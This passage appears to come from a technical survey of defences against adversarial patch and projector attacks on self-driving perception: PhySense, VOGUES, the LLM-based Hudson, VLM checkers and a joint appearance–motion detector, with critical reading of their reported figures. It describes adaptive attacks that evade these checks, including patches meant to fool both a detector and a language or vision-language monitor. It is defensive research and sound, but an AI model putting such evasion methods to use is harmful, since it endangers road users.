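The estimates also assume that the check uses no context data. If the check used vehicle speeds, the attacker would need to falsify the speed as well. Man and colleagues consider this difficult because attacking a vehicle's speed sensor requires equipment within a few centimetres of the sensor. The attacker would also have to understand each sensor system and coordinate the attacks precisely while both vehicles were moving.

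How much protection this offers depends on where the speed comes from. In the road tests, it came from the dashboard camera's GPS receiver, and an attacker can fake GPS signals from much farther away than a few centimetres. A vehicle could compare the GPS speed with the wheel sensors before passing it to the track classifier. An attacker would then have to falsify both so that they matched.

Man and colleagues also propose varying the vehicle's speed, or its camera's direction or focal length, so that an attacker could not compute a suitable pattern in advance. They did not test this. Varying the camera could cause false alarms unless the software corrected the boxes for every change, because the track classifier learns where objects of each class usually appear. Turning the camera by one degree moves everything in the earlier examples by 17 pixels.

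## Adding three-dimensional motion, object parts and scene rules

An attacker who can reshape an object's box can sometimes make a car's track pass for a person's, because the basic check uses only the box. Three systems from 2024 use more information. PhySense estimates each object's size and motion in three dimensions and accounts for how objects affect one another. VOGUES checks for an object's parts, and Hudson uses a language model to check whether the scene makes sense.

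The value of extra evidence depends on whether the attack that fools the detector also corrupts that evidence. Suppose one in ten patches fools the detector and one in ten fools a second source of evidence. One in a hundred patches will fool both if the failures are independent, but one in ten will if the same patches fool both, in which case the second source adds no protection.

### From flat boxes to objects in space

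A single image does not directly show how far away an object is, so *PhySense* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses a neural network to estimate the distance from the camera image. (A different team published BDD100K, though its lead author is also named Yu.) For each detected object, the network outputs the eight corners of a box in world coordinates. The car 20 m ahead in the earlier examples should become a box about 1.8 m wide, 1.5 m high and 4.5 m long.

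The average of the eight corners gives the object's position, and changes in position give its velocity and acceleration. Because these are measured in world coordinates, they distinguish a car keeping pace with the ego vehicle from a person standing in front of it when the ego vehicle is stopped. These two cases can look alike in two-dimensional tracks.

PhySense computes acceleration along each axis from three successive positions:

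a(t) = F² × [c(t) − 2c(t − 1/F) + c(t − 2/F)]

Here c is the object's position and F is the number of frames per second. Squaring the frame rate magnifies small errors, so if the latest position is wrong by 0.1 m, the acceleration is wrong by 2.5 m/s² at 5 frames per second and by 90 m/s² at 30. Yu and colleagues leave out vertical motion because it is usually small compared with the measurement noise.

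### Four kinds of evidence

PhySense uses an object's size to estimate its class. For each dimension, it divides the objects in a training dataset into size ranges and counts how many objects of each class are in each range. If 60 training objects were between 1.7 and 1.9 m wide and 57 of them were cars, a new object in that range has a 95% probability of being a car.

Texture helps identify an object's class because metal bodywork and cloth look different close up. PhySense samples eight small regions inside the object's box and records which neighbours of each pixel are brighter than it. Each pixel has eight neighbours, so there are 256 possible patterns. A model made of decision trees predicts the class from how often each pattern occurs.

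PhySense predicts an object's behaviour, such as "vehicle turning left", using a bidirectional LSTM that processes the object's position, velocity, acceleration and size over time. Yu and colleagues trained the LSTM on 13,857 labelled examples. Simple physical rules then correct its output. For example, if the LSTM assigns 50% to "car following its lane", 20% to "parked car" and 30% to "pedestrian crossing", but the object is clearly moving, the rules set "parked car" to zero and rescale the other two to 62.5% and 37.5%.

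The last kind of evidence is how other road users behave around the object. A driver behind a mislabelled car still matches its speed and keeps a distance from it. PhySense treats two objects as interacting if their paths cross and both will soon reach that point at about the same time, or if they are close enough to risk a collision. It uses further rules to distinguish 25 types of interaction, such as a vehicle yielding to a cyclist.

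### Scoring a whole scene

PhySense combines this evidence in a conditional random field (CRF), a graph for labelling several related things together. Each object is a node, and a link joins any two objects that interact. Every possible labelling of the scene receives a score, called its energy:

E = Σₖ [ Σ_f p(yₖ | f) + w₁(yₖ) × Σ_b p_b(k) ] + Σ₍ₖ,ⱼ₎ w₂(yₖ, yⱼ)

The label being considered for object k is yₖ. The first term adds the probabilities of that label given each attribute f (size and texture). The second adds the probabilities p_b(k) of all behaviours b that belong to the label's class, multiplied by a learned weight w₁. For each pair of interacting objects, the last term adds a learned weight w₂ that depends on both labels. The method chooses the labelling with the highest energy, whereas in physics the lowest is usually preferred. Training adjusts the weights so that the correct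 labelling has a higher energy than the wrong ones.

In this example, the ego vehicle is following car A, which is following car B. A van hides part of car A, and a patch on car A has made the detector label it "person". The numbers below are invented, size is a single number, and w₁ is 1.

| Evidence | A is a car | A is a person | B is a car | B is a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
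| Texture | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Behaviour | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Total | 1.40 | 1.60 | 2.65 | 0.35 |

Car A's own evidence makes it look slightly more like a person, so PhySense would accept the false label without the link between the two cars. Suppose w₂ is 0.6 for two interacting cars, 0.2 for a car and a person, and 0.1 for two people. Labelling both objects as cars then scores 1.40 + 2.65 + 0.60 = 4.65, while labelling A as a person and B as a car scores 1.60 + 2.65 + 0.20 = 4.45. The two labellings that make B a person score about 2. PhySense would therefore choose "car" for both, raise an alarm about A, and offer "car" as the corrected label.

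With five classes and ten objects, there are almost ten million possible labellings, too many to score one by one. PhySense instead uses belief propagation, which repeatedly updates each object's class estimate using those of its neighbours. It also saves computation by carrying labels over from earlier frames, as long as they still match the detector's output.

### How well PhySense worked

Yu and colleagues tested PhySense with YOLOv3 and SORT on the same five classes that Man and colleagues used. They adapted three published attacks, two using patches and one using a projector, and rotated the patterns to match each target's angle. The results cover only objects that the detector classified correctly without the attack and incorrectly with it.

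| Dataset | Patch size | Attacked objects | TPR | Correct label restored | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | Large | 15,810 | 99.65% | 98.34% | 5.14% |
| nuScenes | Small | 16,833 | 100% | 98.15% | 4.76% |
| KITTI | Large | 3,737 | 100% | 99.99% | 0% |
| KITTI | Small | 4,263 | 100% | 99.99% | 0% |
| Carla | Large | 13,089 | 99.88% | 98.86% | 5.05% |
| Carla | Small | 13,252 | 99.85% | 98.94% | 5.23% |

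Detection exceeded 99%, but correction did so only on KITTI, although Yu and colleagues summarise both as over 99%. Most errors were confusions between cars and trucks, which matter little because a vehicle should respond to both in much the same way. The false negative rate of about 5.5% on nuScenes is harder to explain. Yu and colleagues define it as the share of objects that both the detector and PhySense mislabel, so it should be below 2% if PhySense restores 98% of labels.

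The false positive rate on nuScenes and Carla is about the same as the 5% that Man and colleagues reported for their check on BDD100K. The main gain is the corrected label, which is more useful to the planning software than an alarm.

Size contributed most to the corrections. When Yu and colleagues removed it and retrained the system, the share of correct labels restored fell from 98.3% to 70.2%. Removing behaviour reduced it to 83.3%, texture to 87.0% and interactions to 88.6%.

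Yu and colleagues also ran PercepGuard on their data. It detected 95.9% of attacks, but its false positive rate was 23.3%, close to the 23.6% that Liu and colleagues later found on nuScenes. It often mistook pedestrians and cyclists for vehicles. Yu and colleagues give two reasons. One is that they trained it with boxes that attacks had distorted, whereas Man and colleagues trained it only on unattacked tracks. This may have made the rerun unfairly harsh. The other is a real weakness in PercepGuard. When the detector missed an object for a few frames, the object seemed to jump, and PercepGuard mistook the jump for high speed.

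(Liu and colleagues reran PhySense as well, for comparison with their own defence.)

PhySense added an average of 0.037 seconds per input on a powerful desktop computer, during which a vehicle at 15 m/s travels about half a metre. The main steps, of which texture analysis was the slowest, would take 0.070 seconds if run one after another, so Yu and colleagues ran many of them in parallel. In the simulator, the extra delay moved the vehicle's path by less than 3 cm on average.

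### Road tests with a Tesla

For the road tests, Yu and colleagues drove a Tesla Model 3 for 8.6 hours through parking lots, residential areas and main roads. They attacked two target vehicles, a small two-door car and an SUV, using printed patches, screens or a 4,000-lumen projector. The team tested PhySense on recordings from the Tesla's cameras, so the results show how it handles real footage but not how a Tesla would respond to the attacks.

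PhySense restored labels almost as often as it did on the datasets. The rate dropped slightly because passing people and vehicles blocked the view of the target. Screens and projectors often failed in daylight, so those tests took place in the evening or in garages. The average delay was 0.039 seconds.

### Does the new evidence fail independently?

PhySense's sources of evidence are not fully independent. Size, behaviour and interactions all depend on the network that estimates the three-dimensional boxes, and that network receives the same camera image as the detector. A patch that distorted the network's output would affect all three. Texture does not depend on this network, but it comes from the surface that the attacker covers.

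Interactions provide a partial safeguard because they involve other vehicles. An attacker with a patch on one car has little influence over where the network places the car in front of it.

The adaptive tests did not settle the matter. Parts of PhySense have no gradients for an attacker to follow, so Yu and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which generates many patterns, keeps the best and varies them. They tried three strategies:

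| What the attacker targeted | Patterns that got past PhySense at least once |
|---|---|
| Texture and behaviour analysis | 12% |
| The final outputs of the detector and PhySense | 7% |
| Labels carried over from earlier frames | 0% |

Most patterns failed because they could not keep the two outputs in agreement over time. On the road, such attacks rarely succeeded.

These results are encouraging, but the search for attack patterns was weak. Each candidate had to be run through the whole system on all the training examples, and Yu and colleagues accept that an attacker with more time could do better. None of the strategies targeted the size estimate, although the removal tests suggest it matters most. An attacker who knew the three-dimensional network could use its gradients to compute a patch that made a car look as narrow as a person to both networks. Testing this attack would show how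 independent the evidence is.

A different sensor would make the check more independent. Yu and colleagues also tried building the three-dimensional boxes from lidar, but accuracy fell to 85.6% because the lidar software sometimes missed objects even without an attack.

### Checking an object's parts

VOGUES, by Muller and colleagues, checks that every object in the output has the parts of its class, such as wheels and bumpers for a car or a head and limbs for a person. It also checks that every set of parts belongs to an object in the output. They built VOGUES mainly to detect attacks on the tracker, including tracker hijacking, which the basic check misses, but it also detects misclassification and removal attacks.

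For each frame, VOGUES does the following:

1. A separate network finds and crops each object in the original image.
2. A pose estimator marks the object's visible parts, up to 20 points on a vehicle.
3. The software groups the points into one set per object and draws a box around each set.
4. Within each class, it pairs these boxes with the boxes from the detector and tracker. A pair needs an IoU of at least 0.5, and each box can belong to only one pair. A box without a partner triggers an alarm.
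5. If everything pairs up, an LSTM predicts the next arrangement of the parts from earlier frames and compares it with the actual arrangement. A poor match also triggers an alarm.

If an attacker relabels the car ahead as a person, the detector outputs one person and no car, while the pose estimator finds the parts of a car. The detected person doesn't match the car parts, so VOGUES can raise an alarm in the first frame, whereas the basic check needs several frames before it can judge a new track.

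The IoU threshold matters for attacks that stretch a box. Suppose an attacker makes the box around a parked car 2.5 times as wide, so that it reaches into the ego vehicle's lane. All the car's parts lie inside the larger box, but they fill at most 40% of it, which is below the threshold.

The LSTM in the last step is meant to catch adaptive attackers, who may try to move the parts along with the box. Some points, such as a person's head and neck, are harder to move than others, so these attacks often leave limbs at impossible angles. Muller and colleagues trained the LSTM on about 13,000 videos of human actions and 606 driving videos to recognise normal sequences.

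### What VOGUES detected

In digital tests, Muller and colleagues attacked 19,562 images of people and 197 driving videos from BDD100K. VOGUES detected 99.49% of the attacks on pedestrians and all of those on vehicles. The rates were the same for misclassification, removal and two kinds of attack on the tracker. If VOGUES caught one kind of attack on an image, it caught all four, so the noise that fooled the detector or tracker did not seem to disturb the pose estimator. This is good evidence that the pose estimator fails independently of the detector and tracker when the attacker does not know of VOGUES.

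The physical tests used screens and projectors.

| Target | Attack | Videos | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | Tracker hijacking | 33 | 90.9% |
| Vehicles | Misclassification | 36 | 91.67% |
| Pedestrians | Tracker hijacking | 16 | 100% |
| Pedestrians | Misclassification | 16 | 100% |

In total, VOGUES detected 95 of 101 attacks, which is the 94.06% that Muller and colleagues report. But the pedestrian videos came from a fixed surveillance camera. On the road, VOGUES detected 63 of 69 attacks, or 91.3%. It missed attacks in scenes where the parts are hard to see, such as those with distant vehicles in the dark.

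The false positive rate (FPR) was 1.78% on 1,600 unattacked driving samples and 2.98% on 1,442 surveillance samples. The published overall rate of 3.29% cannot be right because it is higher than both. Weighting the two rates by sample size gives 2.3%. Most false alarms came from the pose estimator, which sometimes found two sets of parts on one object. The FPR rose to 20.2% in sports footage, which had blurred crowds and contorted poses.

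In a comparison on BDD100K, the attacker made stop signs appear to the detector as pedestrians. VOGUES detected 98.48% of these attacks, slightly fewer than the 99% Muller and colleagues report for PercepGuard, but its FPR was 1.78% rather than 5%. They suggest running such defences together. The two would complement each other because VOGUES cannot detect object creation, since a realistic picture of a person has a head and limbs like a real one, while a check on tracks can catch some of these pictures, as it did in PercepGuard's road tests.

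VOGUES ran at 23 frames per second on a laptop with a modest graphics processor.

### Making the parts agree with the lie

Muller and colleagues say an adaptive attacker must change the image 30 times more strongly than in earlier attacks on trackers, but also give a figure of 49.9% more strongly than in a non-adaptive attack. The 49.9% seems to be the size of the change itself, since the adaptive attacks changed the average pixel by 127.27 of 255 brightness levels, which is 49.9% of the full range. If so, the two figures are compatible, because the earlier attacks would have changed pixels by about 4 levels, a thirtieth as much, which would be almost invisible.

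Without the LSTM, the corresponding figure was 21.9%, so checking how the parts move more than doubled the change an attacker needed. A change of half the brightness range would be obvious to anyone nearby and would require a very bright projector.

The difficulty comes mostly from that brightness. In the digital tests, the attacker had no limits and always succeeded eventually. In 40 simulated driving videos, Muller and colleagues then restricted the changes to surfaces a projector could reach but left the projector's power unlimited, and the success rate fell by only 15%. When they tried adaptive attacks with a real projector, the surrounding light weakened the patterns, and VOGUES detected every attack that fooled the vehicle's perception.

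Xie and colleagues got much less favourable results when they tested VOGUES on person-following drones. They attacked the drone's tracker with a pattern on an umbrella, and had to rebuild VOGUES's LSTM because the original was not public.

| Situation | Share of cases in which VOGUES raised an alarm |
|---|---|
| Person without an umbrella | 3.7% |
| Person with a harmless umbrella | 66.3% |
| Attack that ignored VOGUES | 88.8% |
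| Attack adapted to VOGUES | 52.4% |

The adapted attack caused fewer alarms than an ordinary umbrella, so an alarm in this setting is almost useless for telling whether an attack is under way. Part of the problem is specific to drones that look down on people under umbrellas. But self-driving cars also encounter umbrellas and people behind parked cars, and a system that relies on detecting certain parts will have trouble whenever something covers them.

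### Hudson: asking a language model

Hudson, introduced in *Enhancing LLM-based Autonomous Driving Agents to Mitigate Perception Attacks*, replaces learned patterns of motion with general knowledge about traffic. It turns the output of the driving software into a written description, which includes the labels, positions and speeds of nearby objects as well as the lanes, weather and type of road. A language model then looks for three kinds of inconsistency:

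- Context, such as a stop sign on a highway.
- Movement, such as a pedestrian at 70 km/h.
- Changes over time, such as a pedestrian that becomes a vehicle in the next frame.

The model also recommends an action, such as slowing down or changing lanes. The tests ran Hudson in the Carla simulator with GPT-4 and two small open models, Llama 3 and Gemma. All three are now well behind current models, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

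Across 3,300 attacks of various kinds, GPT-4 detected an inconsistency in 83.3% and chose a safe action in 86.4%. Llama detected an inconsistency in 63.6% and Gemma in 73.6%. Without the instructions, GPT-4 detected no attacks and chose a safe action in only 14.5% of cases.

GPT-4 detected every misclassification, including stop signs relabelled as speed limit signs, a change that a class–track check cannot detect. It did much worse against attacks on the tracker, detecting only 25.2% of cases in which the attacker moved a pedestrian's box into the vehicle's path.

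The perfect score is due in large part to the design of the test. Each description contained four frames from before the attack and three from during it, so the correct label was always available for comparison. GPT-4's stated reason was a change over time in 449 of the 700 misclassification cases and context in the other 251. A simple rule that flags any change of label would catch the first group without a language model. If an object has the false label from the moment it comes into view, the label doesn't change, so detection has to rely on context alone.

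GPT-4 also flagged 7 of 100 ordinary scenes as inconsistent. Five had no other objects near the vehicle, which it labeled unrealistic. In the other two, a fault in the simulator had changed an object's identity number. Real trackers make similar mistakes when one object passes in front of another, so this kind of false alarm could be more common on the road.

The models responded too slowly for direct use in a vehicle. GPT-4 took 11.8 seconds on average, during which a car at 15 m/s travels 177 m. Gemma, the fastest, took 2.4 seconds, during which the car travels 36 m.

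Hudson adds background knowledge but little new evidence about the scene. Its language model receives only a text description from the perception software, so it cannot detect a false report that is consistent with everything else. Hudson uses text because a model that takes images as input can itself be fooled by them, possibly by the same patch that fools the detector.

### Vision-language models as checkers

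Later work has tested that concern on vision-language models (VLMs), which take both images and text. In *Toward Inherently Robust VLMs Against Visual Perception Attacks*, MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2025) trained VLMs for sign recognition, lane keeping and vehicle detection. Under attacks not included in training, the VLMs' accuracy fell by less than 8% on average, compared with 33% to 74% for conventional networks. The researchers also explored running VLMs alongside a vehicle's existing perception software, where they could provide a second check.

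VLMs do much worse when the attacker targets them directly. Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, compared five compact VLMs with six object detectors. For each model, they computed a patch meant to stop the model from locating a person when placed on that person's body. They counted only images in which the model still located the person when a plain grey square of the same size replaced the patch, so that a failure was due to the patch's pattern and not to the area it covered.

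| Models | Failure rate on ordinary photographs | Failure rate on street scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Detectors | 18.2–78.3% | 25.3–86.1% |
| VLMs | 9.2–57.7% | 5.8–39.7% |

The ranges overlap, so choosing a VLM does not by itself make a checker robust. Three of the VLMs, which write a box's coordinates as ordinary text, nearly always produced a box, but under attack it was often in the wrong place. A checker that fails this way gives a false answer with no sign of an error.

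These patches hid people instead of changing their class. Liang and colleagues added them digitally and computed each one for a single model. The benchmark therefore shows that VLMs are vulnerable, but not whether one patch can fool a detector and a VLM at the same time, as an adaptive attacker would need to.

Other researchers have used these models as monitors. *Don't Lag, RAG* (2025) describes a VLM that looks for adversarial patches using stored examples. For the smallest patches, its accuracy rose from 50% with no examples to 85% with four. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) covers a task closer to a class–track check, in which language models judge whether a driving system's planned path matches its stated reasoning. Given only the path's coordinates, the models scored 0.56 to 0.62 on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. Adding the path's position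 relative to the lanes raised the scores to 0.65 to 0.82. False alarms were still common, and some unsafe paths matched their stated reasoning perfectly.

The gain from lane positions suggests that a VLM would judge tracks better if it received speeds in metres per second rather than a list of boxes. Even so, the survey *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025) notes that large models need a lot of computing power to run continuously in a vehicle and introduce new vulnerabilities. *Towards Systematic Qualification of Vision-Language Models for Automotive Perception Systems* (2026) reports that VLM-based perception is non-deterministic, which makes it hard to set a reliable alarm threshold.

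A VLM can be used only during training, so that the vehicle does not have to run it. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes how to transfer a VLM's knowledge to small, fast sign classifiers. The researchers stuck printed strips on a real 35 mph speed limit sign and photographed it from four distances. Four ordinary classifiers identified the sign in 6 of 16 attempts, and versions trained with the VLM did so in 12. The method could help with road signs, where tracks are no use. But the strips were designed to fool other networks, so the test does not show how accurate these classifiers would be against a pattern designed to fool them.

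## Joint models of appearance and motion that also correct the label

PercepGuard and PhySense analyse an object's appearance and motion separately and combine the results at the end. *Physics-Aware Spatiotemporal Consistency for Transferable Defense of Autonomous Driving Perception* describes a defence that processes both in one network, so that an object's motion can change how the network interprets its appearance. If the two disagree strongly, the defence raises an alarm and replaces the label with the class that the motion suggests.

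### Nine numbers for each frame

Liu and colleagues describe an object's state in each frame by nine numbers:

s = (x, y, l, w, h, v₁, v₂, a₁, a₂)

Here x and y are the object's position on the ground, and l, w and h are its length, width and height in metres. v and a are its velocity and acceleration in the two ground directions. All nine values come from a three-dimensional box estimated from the camera image, as in PhySense. For the car 20 m ahead in the earlier examples, the forward velocity would be 15 m/s, and the sideways velocity and both accelerations would be zero.

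Three of these numbers describe size, so the class that the network derives from "motion" also depends on the object's size. Size contributed more than any other evidence to PhySense's corrections. It may matter just as much here, but Liu and colleagues did not test their system without it.

As in PhySense, small errors in the bounding boxes make the estimated velocity and acceleration fluctuate. Liu and colleagues use this jitter, which most systems treat as noise, as evidence of an attack. They argue that a patch disturbs the boxes as well as the class, so an attacked object should have a less steady track.

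Boxes were less steady in the road tests by Man and colleagues than in simulated attacks, which offers some support for treating jitter as a sign of an attack. But that comparison was between real and simulated attacks, so the camera, the darkness or the moving vehicles could have caused the difference. Jitter is useful evidence only if attacks cause more of it than ordinary driving does.

### Separating smooth movement from jitter

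The network encodes the nine numbers twice, each time with the formula

γ(s) = [cos(2πMs), sin(2πMs)]

where M is a matrix whose entries start as random numbers. The entries are small in one encoding, which is meant to capture smooth movement, and large in the other, which is meant to capture jitter.

The encoding is much less sensitive to small speed errors with M = 0.01 than with M = 1. Suppose an error in the boxes changes a car's measured speed from 15.0 to 15.3 m/s. The cosine changes from 0.59 to 0.57 with M = 0.01, but from 1.00 to −0.31 with M = 1.

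Liu and colleagues call the two encodings low-frequency and high-frequency, but each encodes the state in a single frame, and neither measures how quickly something changes over time. The network can recognise jitter only from the velocity and acceleration, or by comparing frames in later layers.

### Using motion to query appearance

For appearance, the network reuses features the detector has already computed for the area inside the object's box. This saves time, but the patch has already affected those features. The defence also needs access to the detector's internals, whereas PercepGuard needs only the detector's output.

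Appearance and motion then pass through three layers as separate streams. Each layer does the following:

1. It combines information across frames within each stream, using self-attention, which learns how much weight each frame should have.
2. It forms two queries from the motion stream, one for smooth movement and one for jitter. A query is a list of numbers that the layer compares with the appearance features, giving more weight to those that match better. Each query produces a weighted average of the features.
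3. It subtracts one average from the other. The difference should be small for an unattacked object and larger for an attacked one.
4. A small network turns the two averages and their difference into a correction, which the layer adds to the appearance stream.

The motion stream receives no correction from the appearance stream. A patch can therefore affect the motion stream only by changing the boxes.

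### TAME energy and the switching rule

After the last layer, one classifier computes class probabilities P from appearance and another computes probabilities Q from motion. Trajectory–Appearance Mutual Exclusion (TAME) energy is Liu and colleagues' name for the measure E introduced earlier, the sum of the two Kullback–Leibler divergences between P and Q:

E = Σ (P − Q) × ln(P / Q)

The system outputs the most likely class based on appearance if E is at most 0.2, and the most likely class based on motion otherwise. The table gives four worked examples with only two classes, person and car.

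| Appearance (person, car) | Motion (person, car) | E | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.10 | 0.80, 0.20 | 0.08 | Person, from appearance |
| 0.90, 0.10 | 0.10, 0.90 | 3.5 | Car, from motion |
| 0.60, 0.40 | 0.40, 0.60 | 0.16 | Person, from appearance |
| 0.99, 0.01 | 0.49, 0.51 | 2.3 | Car, from motion |

The first row could represent a real person, and the second a car that an attacker has relabelled. In the third row, the two classifiers rank different classes highest, but their confidence is so low that E stays below the threshold.

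The last row shows a weakness in the rule, which ignores how confident the motion classifier is. If the object is a real person, the system replaces a correct, nearly certain label with a near-random guess. The system could still raise an alarm but change the label only when the motion classifier is confident.

Training lowers E for unattacked objects. For attacked objects, it adds a penalty of max(0, 0.9 − E), which is zero once E reaches 0.9. Training therefore requires examples of attacks, which PercepGuard does not need.

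In Liu and colleagues' plotted examples, E stays around 0.05 without an attack and rises to between 0.6 and 0.9 during one, still much lower than the 3.5 in the table. If there are two classes, and "person" gets 90% from appearance and 50% from motion, E is 0.88. An energy in this range can therefore mean that the motion classifier is undecided rather than confident in the true class.

Hard braking can also briefly raise E to the threshold or slightly above it, without any attack. The published rule checks each frame separately. Attacks keep E high for much longer, so requiring several high frames in a row would prevent many of these false alarms.

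### Results on nuScenes

Liu and colleagues trained the system on about 5,000 objects from BDD100K, using YOLOv8 as the detector and SORT as the tracker. They tested it against three published attacks: RP2, which computes patches that work from many angles and distances; CAPatch, a patch attack first designed to fool image-captioning systems; and SLAP, which projects light onto the target. They added all the attack patterns digitally, rotating them to match each object's position, and did no road tests.

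Against the largest RP2 patches on nuScenes, the system had a TPR of 93.5% and an FPR of 4.1%, and it restored the correct label for 92.1% of the misclassified objects. It took 19 milliseconds per frame on workstation graphics processors, during which a vehicle at 15 m/s travels about 0.3 m. Liu and colleagues do not name the network that estimates the three-dimensional boxes, so it is unclear whether the 19 milliseconds includes running that network.

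Five other defences were run on the same task. Among them, DiffPure regenerates the image to remove the attack, PatchGuard limits how much a small region can affect the result, and DetectorGuard looks for objects hidden from the detector.

| Defence | TPR | Correct label restored | FPR | Published miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 54.6% | 27.1% | 36.5% | 24.1% |
| PatchGuard | 61.2% | 33.8% | 21.9% | 20.8% |
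| DetectorGuard | 74.1% | 61.2% | 18.4% | 16.2% |
| PercepGuard | 86.3% | 73.1% | 23.6% | 15.1% |
| PhySense | 91.5% | 86.5% | 8.8% | 7.1% |
| Liu and colleagues | 93.5% | 92.1% | 4.1% | 3.5% |

The comparison is hard on DetectorGuard, because these attacks change an object's class instead of hiding it.

### Why the rival defences did worse than in their own tests

PercepGuard's FPR is 23.6% here but was 5% in its designers' own test, and the change of dataset probably explains part of the gap. Liu and colleagues do not say whether they retrained PercepGuard for nuScenes.

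Tracking errors may also have contributed. Liu and colleagues used SORT, while the original test used the annotators' object identities, so more of the SORT tracks may have contained mix-ups and jumps.

When Yu and colleagues reran PercepGuard, it restored 72.7% of labels, and its false positive rate was almost the same as first reported. The similar rate is weaker confirmation than it seems because both teams probably prepared the data in the same way. Both used exactly 21,763 clips from nuScenes and 5,212 from KITTI.

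PhySense also did worse in the rerun than in its designers' own test with large patches on nuScenes, where it detected 99.65% of attacks and restored 98.3% of labels. Both figures are higher than the new system's results. The detector and patches were different, so this does not show that PhySense is better, but the new system's lead does depend on how well Liu and colleagues ran PhySense.

Liu and colleagues' system did not outperform PhySense in all of their own tests. Across 27 combinations of attack, patch size and dataset, PhySense had the higher TPR in four and the lower FPR in three others. It also restored more labels in two combinations, both on BDD100K, the dataset on which Liu and colleagues trained their system. In one of these, with medium CAPatch patches, PhySense restored 91.5% of labels and the new system restored 85.4%.

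### False positive and miss rates that do not add up

Liu and colleagues define the FPR as the share of unattacked objects that the defence wrongly treats as attacked. It should therefore be the same for every attack they test if the data and threshold stay the same. On nuScenes, however, they report an FPR of 4.1% with large RP2 patches, 7.5% with small SLAP patterns and 12.5% in one of the adaptive tests, without explaining the differences.

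The definition of a false positive that Yu and colleagues used for PhySense suggests a possible reason. They counted one when PhySense changed a class that the detector had right. If Liu and colleagues did the same in attacked videos, their "unattacked" objects would include some whose patch had failed to fool the detector. The FPR would then vary with the attack and not measure false alarms in ordinary traffic.

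The miss rates are also inconsistent. Liu and colleagues define a miss as an attacked object that is still misclassified after the defence has run. The correction rate and the miss rate should therefore add up to 100%, but the sum is 95.6% for their own system and 51.2% for DiffPure. If a miss instead meant an attack that raised no alarm, the TPR and the miss rate should add up to 100%, but the sum is 97.0% for their own system and 101.4% for PercepGuard. The TPRs and correction rates are easier to interpret, so the rest of this section relies mainly on them.

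### Transfer to other detectors

Liu and colleagues also tested the trained system with two detectors that were not used in training, Faster R-CNN and CenterNet. The table shows the results on BDD100K with medium RP2 patches.

| Detector | TPR | Correct label restored | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8 (used in training) | 93.6% | 92.8% | 3.9% |
| Faster R-CNN | 84.2% | 78.9% | 8.9% |
| CenterNet | 83.2% | 77.5% | 9.5% |

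The share of labels left uncorrected roughly tripled, from 7.2% to 21.1% with Faster R-CNN, and the FPR more than doubled, though Liu and colleagues call this a small drop. Changing the dataset had much less effect. With YOLOv8 and the same attack, the system corrected 90.6% of labels on nuScenes and 96.0% on KITTI. The lowest correction rate in any transfer test was 71.3%, for CenterNet on nuScenes under the SLAP attack.

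It is surprising that the system works with other detectors, because its appearance stream was trained on YOLOv8's internal features, and another detector's features can differ in number and meaning. Liu and colleagues do not explain how they connected the new features without retraining. PercepGuard avoids this problem because it uses boxes and classes, which every detector outputs in much the same form.

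### What each part contributes

Liu and colleagues removed or replaced the parts one at a time to find out which ones matter. These are the results on nuScenes under RP2.

| Version | TPR | Correct label restored | FPR | Published miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 93.5% | 92.1% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| Appearance and motion combined only at the end | 79.0% | 77.2% | 19.0% | 18.0% |
| One motion query instead of two | 81.0% | 79.5% | 16.5% | 16.0% |
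| No correction of the appearance stream | 82.0% | 70.8% | 17.0% | 14.6% |
| No self-attention across frames | 80.0% | 78.5% | 15.5% | 18.1% |
| No jitter encoding | 78.5% | 77.0% | 23.0% | 11.0% |
| No smooth-movement encoding | 81.8% | 80.5% | 21.5% | 13.2% |
| No penalty for low energy under attack | 79.8% | 78.4% | 25.0% | 19.2% |

Without correcting the appearance stream, the system still flags 82.0% of attacks but restores only 70.8% of labels, the lowest correction rate in the table. This supports letting motion influence how the network processes appearance.

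Removing the jitter encoding lowers the TPR by 15 percentage points, more than any other change in the table, so jitter seems to help. But the version without jitter has a higher FPR and a lower miss rate than the version without the smooth encoding. This contradicts Liu and colleagues' explanation that losing the jitter encoding mainly causes missed attacks and losing the smooth one mainly causes false alarms.

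Each change lowers the TPR by 11 to 15 points and multiplies the FPR by about four to six, and this similarity is also puzzling. It could arise if the threshold of 0.2 suited only the full system, and Liu and colleagues do not say whether they adjusted it for each version. An unsuitable threshold may also have affected their test of a simpler measure, the sum of the absolute differences between P and Q, which had a TPR of only 71.0%. For the harmless pair (0.9, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.2), this measure is 0.2, already at the threshold, while TAME energy is 0.08.

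(They also report these tests for SLAP on nuScenes, but the full system's scores there match its BDD100K results instead.)

### Three adaptive attacks

Liu and colleagues tested three adaptive attack strategies on nuScenes, assuming an attacker who knows the parameters of both the detector and the defence but cannot control the tracker. The first penalises sudden changes in the boxes' velocity and acceleration. The second targets the defence directly, pushing the appearance classifier towards the false class while lowering the TAME energy. The third is meant to suppress the jitter encoding.

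| Attack | TPR | Correct label restored | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, not adaptive | 93.5% | 92.1% | 4.1% |
| Smoother boxes | 80.5% | 78.6% | 11.8% |
| Lower TAME energy | 76.1% | 72.4% | 12.5% |
| Suppressed jitter encoding | 78.4% | 72.5% | 12.1% |

With the most effective strategy, about one in four misclassified objects raises no alarm. In the example Liu and colleagues plot, the energy under adaptive attack stays around the 0.2 threshold, above the normal level of 0.05. A lower threshold might catch more of these attacks but would cause more false alarms, for instance during hard braking.

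Liu and colleagues do not report the misclassification rate, which would test their claim that smoothing the boxes weakens the attack. They calculate all their detection and correction rates only over objects whose class the attack has already changed. Without the misclassification rate, readers also cannot calculate the ASR, so these results are not directly comparable with those of PercepGuard's adaptive tests.

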